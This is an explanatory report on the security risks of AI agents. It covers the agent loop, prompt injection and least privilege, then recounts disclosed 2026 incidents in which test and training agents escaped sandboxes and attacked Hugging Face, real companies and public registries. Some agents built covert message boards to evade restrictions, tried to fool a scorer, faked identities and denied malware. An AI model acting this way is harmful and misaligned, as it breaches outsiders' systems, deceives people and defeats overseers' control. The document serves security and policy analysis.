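# Security risks of AI agents in personal and commercial use, and the case for regulating them after agent-caused intrusions

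## Why an AI agent can cause an intrusion and a chatbot cannot

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on computers as well as write text. Its tools may include a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment service. People use agents to write software, sort inboxes and book appointments, and businesses connect them to customer databases and accounting systems. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Such an event is an unintended intrusion, in which an agent enters a system without the system owner's permission and nobody running the agent asked it to.

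People disagree about how the law should respond. Proposals range from relying on ordinary security practice and existing statutes, to making the companies involved liable in new ways, to requiring incident reports and giving a public authority the power to halt a model. All of these proposals rest on the fairly mechanical question of how software that produces text gets into somebody else's computer.

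### The agent loop

At an Anthropic developer conference in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

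*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. When a user types a request, the software around the model, called the harness or scaffolding, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a note about the computer in use. The model processes this combined text, called the prompt, and generates either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which generates the next reply. The turn ends when a reply contains no tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

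The model itself only produces text. The harness treats certain replies as commands and executes them. The same model can therefore be used in both a chatbot and an agent, and how much damage it can do depends largely on the software and permissions around it.

The user's request, the developer's instructions, the contents of a web page and the error message from a server all reach the model as text in the same prompt. So do some of the limits on the agent. Codex, for example, puts a message near the top of the prompt that describes which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when it should ask the user before running a command. Separate software enforces limits of this kind, but only for the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Bolin explains that tools a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

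A chatbot's suggestion has no effect until a person acts on it. If a chatbot suggests a command that would delete the wrong database, somebody still has to copy the command, open a terminal with enough access and press enter, and may notice the mistake at any of those steps. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes chatbots, which answer users' questions, from agents, which users entrust with multi-step tasks and which can inspect files and execute commands by themselves. NIST limited its request to systems whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and told respondents to leave out ordinary chatbots.

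A chatbot can help a human intruder, but the human still intends the intrusion and carries it out. A product's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a chatbot or an agent. A chat product that searches the web on its own already runs a short version of the agent loop, though its search tool mostly reads information.

### What each addition brings

An agent's operator is the business or person that deploys it and sets its access. Each capability the operator turns on gives the agent more ways to do harm, and those ways differ considerably between capabilities.

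When an agent reads a web page or an incoming email, the text enters the same prompt as the user's request, and anyone could have written it.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system that their holder is allowed access. An agent needs them for most useful work. A system will usually grant access to any holder of valid credentials, whatever their purpose, and log the access as legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom note in their joint guidance for organisations, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), that when someone misuses a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the misuse is detected late.

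Permission to run code is broader than permission for a single task, such as reading a calendar. An agent with a command line can do anything its account is allowed to do, including writing and running new programs, so nobody can list all the possible effects in advance.

An agent that can spend money can make expensive mistakes that are often hard to reverse. It doesn't need a bank card to do this. Companies rent computers by the hour from cloud providers, so an agent with a key to a cloud account can run up a bill as well as open files.

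The time between human checks also matters, because a person who approves each command will catch errors that someone who returns later will miss. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions that build on it. Tasks are also getting longer. In usage data from Codex, Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than a tenth of users managed three or more agents at once at some point in a week. An agent may finish such a long task much sooner than a person would, but that hardly helps a supervisor follow its work.

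### The attack surface and prompt injection

A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider could make it do harm. An agent's attack surface includes its tools, outside data sources and stored memory, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that each one widens it. Some of the dangers are familiar from older software. Attackers can steal an agent's keys, particularly if an organisation never changes them or shares them among several agents, and they can tamper with a third-party tool the agent relies on.

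In prompt injection, a newer kind of attack, someone plants text in a page, file or message, and an agent that reads it wrongly treats it as an instruction. The attacker needs no password or direct access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to the model in a CV, and the model follows it as if the recruiter had written it.

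The title of that essay refers to an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the box for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from all the text so far, and at that level the user's request and a stranger's web page are the same kind of input. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has. Training models to prioritize certain instructions, marking outside text as data and filtering suspicious messages can all make an attack less likely to work, but none of these measures creates a boundary that the model must respect. The conclusion rests on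 how the models work, not on measured rates of successful attacks, and "may never" seems the right strength for it. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response to NIST that draws on the search company Perplexity's experience running agents for millions of users, also lists the separation of code from data among the assumptions that agents undermine.

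Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with less authority tricks it into using its powers on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that, since designers cannot rule the trick out, they should ask what an attacker would get if it worked. The attacker would get whatever the agent's tools allow. Planted text can do little through an agent that only reads public pages. The law firm Mallesons singles out the combination of sensitive data, untrusted content and a means of sending messages to the outside, all of which an ordinary office email assistant has.

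### The accident surface

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker, and the ways this could happen make up its accident surface. NIST lists the risk that an uncompromised model behaves in a way that threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It treats this risk separately from hostile input and deliberately planted backdoors.

One way an agent can cause an intrusion is by mistaking the scope of its task, which is the set of systems on which it may act. People seldom write the scope down in full. Agents are appealing largely because they can work from a loose goal, but to do so the model fills the gaps with whatever seems to fit the prompt. If the prompt misstates a boundary or omits it, the agent can cross the real one without any sign that it has done so. In several of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, an unintended internet connection or a configuration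 error made the incident possible.

Such a mistake is more serious when the agent has more access than its task needs. The long-standing security principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its task requires. This is tedious to follow with agents, because an agent has to stop and ask a human whenever it lacks a permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of the excess access that operators grant instead: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The extra access may do no harm for years, but when the agent makes a mistake, it changes a record instead of getting an error message.

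Persistence is harder to judge, because it is also what people want from an agent. When a server refuses a request, the refusal comes back as text in a tool result, and the model generates a next step. Often that step should be another attempt, since much of programming is trying another way after something fails. Willison calls coding agents "brute force tools" for finding solutions, as advice on how to use them well. But a broken connection and a deliberate prohibition can look much alike in a prompt. A clerk who sees an "access denied" notice will generally assume that somebody decided to deny access. Developers can train a model to stop at such a notice too, and operators can set the harness to halt, but nothing in the basic loop makes it stop.

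The joint guidance uses the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. In its example, an agent told to keep a server running switches off security updates because they require a restart. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to a milder case from the news, in which an assistant booked gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

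Attacks and accidents mostly call for different defences. A filter that catches planted instructions won't prevent an agent from going wrong on honest input, and a clearer task description won't keep an attacker out. Narrowing the agent's access is the large exception, since it limits the damage in both cases. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement in the replies to NIST that the basic principles of computer security still apply to agents but need adapting.

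### An example: the failed invoice

In a hypothetical case, a thirty-person architecture practice runs an agent with access to the office email, a browser and a key to the firm's cloud account, where the billing program keeps its files. The office manager tells the agent that the March invoice to a hotel group has failed and asks it to fix the problem.

When all goes well, the agent searches the email and finds that the invoice was automatically rejected because it lacks a purchase order number. It searches again and finds the number in a message from the hotel group. It uses the cloud key to open the invoice record and adds the number. Then it uses the browser to sign in to the hotel group's supplier website with the practice's login, uploads the corrected invoice and reports back. That takes perhaps a dozen tool calls and saves the manager an hour.

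An attacker could get in at the first step, because anyone can email the practice. A message that looked like billing correspondence could contain planted text, and if the agent treated that text as an instruction, it might put a different bank account on the invoice or send the client's drawings to a stranger. Any web page where outsiders can post offers a similar way in. How far the damage spreads depends on the agent's cloud key. If the key opens the whole account and not just the billing records, the attacker can also reach every project file and rent computers at the practice's expense. The joint guidance describes a similar agent that handles purchasing and has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow gains all of the agent's permissions and approves payments without setting off an alert.

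The same task can lead to an intrusion without an attacker. The hotel group's website refuses the upload because the practice's login has expired. The agent continues its loop by searching for another way in. In an old email thread, it finds a login that a hotel employee once sent to one of the architects for a different job. The login still works, so the agent uploads the invoice and reports success. This is an unintended intrusion because the practice didn't ask for it and the hotel group didn't allow it, though each step looks like normal office work. An agent could also make a more ordinary mistake. If the practice hosts a website for another customer in the same cloud account, an agent looking for the billing settings could change the wrong ones and take that customer's site offline.

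If the manager had pasted the emails into a chatbot and asked for help, it could well have suggested trying the other login. But the manager would have had to type it in, and would more likely have phoned the hotel.

Least privilege would have limited the damage from both the attack and the accident. The practice could give the agent a key that opens only billing records, show it only the correspondence about this invoice, and require the manager's approval before it sends or changes anything. These limits would interrupt the manager more often. The agent would have stopped and asked when it found the login had expired, and a manager who has to answer five such questions per invoice may start to widen the permissions again. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, and they want system designers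 or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

### The parties

In this story, the developer is the company that trained the model or built the agent. The architecture practice is the operator, and the office manager, who set the task, is the user. The hotel group, whose system the agent entered without permission, is the affected organisation.

In practice, the roles of developer, operator and user can overlap or be split further. Somebody who installs an agent on a home computer is both operator and user. A developer that tests its own model is also the operator, as OpenAI was in the test that led to its July disclosure. In other cases, one company trains the model, another builds the agent around it and several more supply tools.

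The affected organisation is in the weakest position because it may have no contract with the developer or the operator, it had no say in the agent's permissions, and its own records may show only a valid login. NIST asked respondents how builders of agents manage the risks to such counterparties, including people who do not use the agent. Even the operator can find it hard to establish the cause. The joint guidance warns that when several agents share a task, scattered logs and opaque reasoning can make it difficult to tell which component or design choice led to the error, and this makes responsibility harder to assign.

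### How widely people use agents

In a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. These figures rely on respondents' own descriptions of their employers, and "scaling" could mean a handful of agents or thousands.

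Counts of individual users come from the companies that sell the products. At its developer day in September, OpenAI said that its agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users and that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). By mid-October the agent products had more than 40 million, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). Chat is still about thirty times as common. But Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest among people other than the software developers for whom OpenAI first built it. These people's jobs may be more like the office manager's.

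## The intrusions that developers have disclosed

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their agents had acted on other people's computer systems without permission. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several developers, also reported a case. Most of the cases began in security tests, which measure how well a model can attack computers so that its developer can decide what safeguards it needs. Others began in training, when a developer gives a model huge numbers of tasks and adjusts it to favour whatever behaviour scored well.

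Many of the security tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a format that human security specialists also train on. The evaluator builds a network for a fictional company, hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on one of the machines, and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The instructions usually leave the method open. Evaluators also tend to switch off the developer's cyber classifiers, which block activity resembling an attack, because they want to measure what the model can do without them. As a result, little except the isolation of the test environment keeps the model from attacking computers outside the test.

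### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and had informed the police, but it did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running the agents. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

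According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. The other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it did most of the damage. Both ran with reduced safeguards in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access.

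The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other. But the sandbox had one opening, an internal store from which agents could install software packages, and many agents shared a single login to it. The trouble with the store had begun two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on files it couldn't open tried to reach the internet through the store, but failed. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and gradually came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had found a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet.

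OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts some six weeks before the July break-in that made the news. In some training runs, which had limited web access by design, agents found login tokens that users had accidentally exposed in public. On 26 May they used the tokens to create pages and a small relay program on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

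OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package store, and the next day a monitoring tool flagged an agent probing other machines on the research network. The staff on call traced this to the test and its improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and staff investigating the outage found the administrator accounts. OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board was.

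On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through a different and previously unknown flaw in the same software. They also built a new message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The counts are approximate because the three investigators, from the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched on the test never found the board.

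On 10 July an agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents uploaded a specially prepared dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose some of the company's credentials. Later that day they were running their own commands on the servers. They got from a single server to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

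By the time the activity ended on 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. The data they took included a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, another security test, from a user's account. They changed one private code repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed and the change did not reach the live service. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

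Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents inferred that the site might hold solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it. In either case, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and a company with no part in it bore the consequences.

The attack also affected two other outside parties. The agents used an exposed login to store files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and launched parts of the attack from there. Modal says that the customer had left the application open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

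Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, agents in later test runs broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and set off an alert there. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

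### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three intrusions by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and found no further case of similar severity.

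All four incidents occurred during capture-the-flag exercises in an environment built by an outside partner, which Anthropic identifies in the July report as Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. The prompts incorrectly stated that Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems were in scope. The models had their normal safety training but ran without cyber classifiers. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each involving about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

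The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut itself off from the machine it was supposed to attack by giving it a network address that another machine was already using. It then tried to end the exercise with the command provided, which failed because Anthropic had set it up wrongly. The model tried to end the exercise seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other routes to the flag and reached an unrelated third party's machine. There it found a password in a file, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run stopped only when the model reached its text limit.

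Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage, according to Anthropic's July assessment. Irregular had invented a company for the exercise, but a real company had nearly the same name. In four runs, the model failed to get the flag from the fictional company, found the real one online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. The model described the site as real in its written reasoning, but still took it to be part of the exercise because the name matched and the network allowed the connection.

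Claude Mythos 5 did harm less directly. Its exercise included a document with instructions for employees of a fictional company to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, but the package did not exist. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name so that the fictional company would install it. Registering with PyPI required an email address, and the email providers the model tried required a phone number. It searched for ways to pay for one, including with cryptocurrency, and failed. After well over a thousand actions, it had found a free email service that PyPI accepted, opened an account and published the package.

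The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

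The fourth case involved an unreleased research model whose target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the exercise was finished. The model searched for the missing machine, scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems with well-known techniques. In its reasoning, the model treated these systems as targets set up for other contestants. When it found evidence that the company was real, it declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging. But when Anthropic later replayed the run many times from the point where the model found the evidence, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of them.

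Anthropic also changed its explanation of the causes. It first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning the models' disposition to act as their developer intends. In September it withdrew the claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, and it now partly blames reckless behaviour and biased reasoning.

The affected organisations contributed little to any of these discoveries. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the first three, and neither had noticed anything.

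### Other developers' models at Irregular

Irregular, which tests models for several developers, told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during a capture-the-flag exercise. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. The name of the fictional target matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website through a basic security flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. As in Anthropic's exercises, OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards, and the model was told in its instructions that there was no internet access.

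Meta confirmed on 5 August that, in a similar case, its model Muse Spark had exploited a vulnerability at another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Willison quotes a statement in which Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* relays a report by the news site The Information that the model also changed the other company's internal systems. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

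In May, during a test run by Irregular, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. It got into one by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in a public code repository. Google says that Gemini ended each intrusion after establishing that it had reached a real company. The intrusions became public on 18 September. According to the press report that Willison quotes, Google had known about them since July but didn't disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google's reason was that they had caused no harm and had ended immediately, so they didn't warrant an announcement. Anthropic did announce an intrusion that its research model had broken off in much the same way, so the two companies apply different standards for disclosure.

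These announcements are easy to count twice. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the disclosures after 30 July all stem from the issue one of its customers reported that day, and that the issue arose from a single test scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular had checked the fictional company's name for overlaps but missed a little-known real domain, which several developers' models then attacked. If that is right, the disclosures by OpenAI and Meta largely describe repeated attacks on the same organisation.

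One faulty scenario seems to explain several of the announcements, and unexpected internet access at the same test firm seems to explain the rest of this group. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, and only the one with Opus 4.7 involved a shared name. Irregular mentions a model that strayed to another site with a similar name and picked up credentials there. One domain also can't account for Google's three companies.

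Accounts differ on whether that access was a mistake. OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration, while Anthropic wrote in July of a misunderstanding with its partner. A source cited in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the test environment had internet access to make the results realistic, and that the companies had never fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes require controlled access. The developers clearly did not intend the models to have access, since their prompts told the models they had none.

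### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On the day that OpenAI disclosed its case at Irregular, AISI published an account of an incident in its own laboratory. Internet access was not in dispute in this case, because AISI had deliberately enabled it so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers.

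AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI stresses that most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the 19 were not separate incidents.

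That agent had searched GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, for words related to its exercise. It found a public software project, apparently mistook it for part of the test, and submitted malicious code. To get the code approved, it created several fake identities. It used one to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the submission, and it emailed the project's maintainers under other invented names. It also tried prompt injection on other people's coding agents. When someone warned publicly that the submission contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

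A maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to the AISI technical paper that Willison summarises. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. By a strict definition, most of this was attempted intrusion and fraud, and the agent gained very little entry to anyone's systems. But it deceived real people, unlike the agents in the incidents at Irregular, which mostly relied on weak passwords and exposed credentials.

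The agent also left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public view. It also opened accounts with outside service providers and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The code was meant for the simulated network, and there is no sign that anyone else's computer contacted the server.

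The task instructions listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, but they did not specify how the agents could and could not use the open internet. In some runs, errors in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. However, AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged the activity as unusual on the morning of 28 July because an agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring specifically for the exercise, and says such monitoring could have caught the agent sooner.

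### Wikis, RubyGems and government websites

In September four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reported that another group of agents had been leaving each other messages, this time on DseWiki, a disused German programming wiki that anyone could edit. The technology site tbreak puts the number of edits at more than 15,000. The agents first tried to write to a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. They posted under 3,700 names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

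Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the agents as models in training and their task as a web research benchmark, which was not about security. Fortune (2026) describes the tasks as evaluations, so it is unclear whether the agents were being trained or tested. Either way, OpenAI had given them web access for reading and did not intend them to publish anything. The agents used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Some posts discussed how to attack the wiki or impersonate its moderators.

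Adding text to a wiki that anyone can edit is a less serious trespass than breaking into a database, but the owners had offered the wiki for people to discuss programming, and thousands of automated messages made it useless for that. The incident also shows that unwanted activity on outside systems can happen without a security exercise or a broken sandbox.

On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites and had been active both before and after the period covered by the original report. A day later Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding more sites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites and confirmed in October that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a public note-taking tool and sent hundreds of thousands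 of queries to its data service. Willison suspects that the same group of agents, or a similar one, was responsible, because the edits to Wikipedia's test pages began on 12 May, a day after the first attempts on the German wikis.

Three of the four researchers later attributed a May attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents. RubyGems is the public registry for software packages in the programming language Ruby, as PyPI is for Python. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* had reported in May that an attacker was targeting the registry's engineers and staff. Hundreds of malicious packages appeared on a Monday and more on the Tuesday, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users. The two accounts probably describe the same event, though the evidence for this is their timing. The researchers call the attack "undisclosed" in their title. If they are right about who was behind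 it, a registry that many programmers depend on had to stop accepting new users and did not learn the cause for about four months.

In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions in Australia about a breach involving government systems, which a press report calls the "Medicare breach" after the country's public health insurance scheme. Kwon said that OpenAI had since added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately and stop training if its models use the internet in ways they shouldn't. This suggests that the breach originated in training.

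Anthropic published a report on 9 October about its agents' activity on several unnamed websites. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and the department did not process them. Anyone can fill in such a form, so the problem was more false information in a government system than unauthorised entry. Willison nevertheless classes the incident among the accidental cyberattacks.

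### Safeguards, internet access and detection

Some incidents were noticed much sooner than others. AISI stopped its agents three days after the unsanctioned activity began, while Anthropic did not find its January case until August. The table compares the security tests with the German wiki case. A dash marks a point that is unclear from the public statements described above.

| Case | Setting | Safeguards | Internet access | Detected by |
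|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Security test | Reduced | Not intended | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Security test | Cyber classifiers off | Not intended | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Security test | Reduced | Not intended | Irregular |
| Meta at Irregular | Security test | — | Not intended | — |
| Google at Irregular | Security test | — | — | — |
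| AISI | Security test | Cyber classifiers off | Intended | AISI's security monitoring |
| OpenAI and the German wikis | Web research task, in training or evaluation | — | Intended for reading only | Outside researchers |

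## The view that these were containment failures, to be fixed by ordinary security practice

One view is that the test environments failed to contain the models, and that this explains nearly everything about these cases. Developers turned off the usual filters and told capable models to attack something, and someone's mistake gave the models a way to reach the internet. The remedy, on this view, is to build test environments the way security engineers have long built systems for running dangerous code.

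### The case for containment

In July Anthropic took roughly this position when it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It argued that models told they were offline could reasonably assume that what they found was part of the exercise. Evaluators make test networks realistic, so a convincing company website was not a clear sign that anything had gone wrong. Anthropic also found no case of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

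The break-ins also took little skill. The models got in through weak passwords, services that required no login and, in one case, a debugging page that displayed credentials to anyone who opened it. Most of Anthropic's proposed fixes are standard security practice: checking every path to the internet before a test starts, watching the logs while it runs, reading more of the transcripts afterwards and holding outside test companies to the same standard. Anthropic also thought that a prompt that clearly stated the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

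McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, makes a similar argument about the attack on Hugging Face in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*. The agents exploited flaws, stole credentials and used them to move to other machines, as human intruders do. McKerchar therefore recommends defences that are decades old. He suggests that organisations leave fewer paths between sensitive systems and the internet, and guard credentials as closely as they guard machines. McKerchar also recommends blocking the general techniques used to exploit flaws, because patches only help against known flaws and the agents used several unknown ones. The attack was noisy, and Hugging Face's existing detection system caught it. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, researchers who studied the timeline said that any capable human team would have used the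 same techniques.

This advice is useful to organisations that may have been affected, because they can change their own passwords but have no say in how OpenAI trains its models.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, is harsher about OpenAI's side of the incident and treats the package store shared by all the agents as bad design. Makers of web browsers assume that hostile code will eventually escape its sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau says OpenAI did not plan for this. A specialist quoted in The Stack recommends running each agent in its own small virtual machine, which makes escape much harder though not impossible. But the agents escaped through the shared store, so isolating each one more strongly would not have closed that route.

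Even in its later and more critical account, Anthropic says that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This strongly supports the containment view. But an open connection explains only how an agent could get out, not why it attacked what it found there. A faulty connection also can't explain AISI's case, where the internet access was deliberate, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges. OpenAI's sandbox did have barriers, and the agents got past them twice through different flaws. Horatau's advice to treat the agents as hostile code may well be right, but it rests on the assumption that the models will behave like hostile code, and other people want that behaviour explained.

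Writing the day after Anthropic's July report, McKerchar warned in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that permission to attack one target does not limit where an agent goes next. A company that uses an agent to test its own systems could find that the agent has targeted its suppliers. McKerchar prefers fixed technical controls but accepts that a model's training and instructions have security value as an extra layer.

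### Anthropic's September revision

When Anthropic revised its July diagnosis on 9 September, it said that it should not have inferred what the models believed from their written reasoning alone. It now saw two faults in the models. The first was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. The second was recklessness, which means continuing to try to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Claude Opus 4.7 was reckless even though it read the evidence correctly.

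A model's written reasoning is poor evidence about whether that same reasoning is biased, so Anthropic also ran experiments. In a resampling experiment, researchers take the record of a run, cut it off at a chosen action and have the model continue from there. They can change only one item in the record, such as a security certificate or a company's name. They repeat this many times, because a model's output varies, use another language model to classify what happens, and compare the results with replays of the unedited record. If a model attacks a target because it takes the target for a simulation, evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often.

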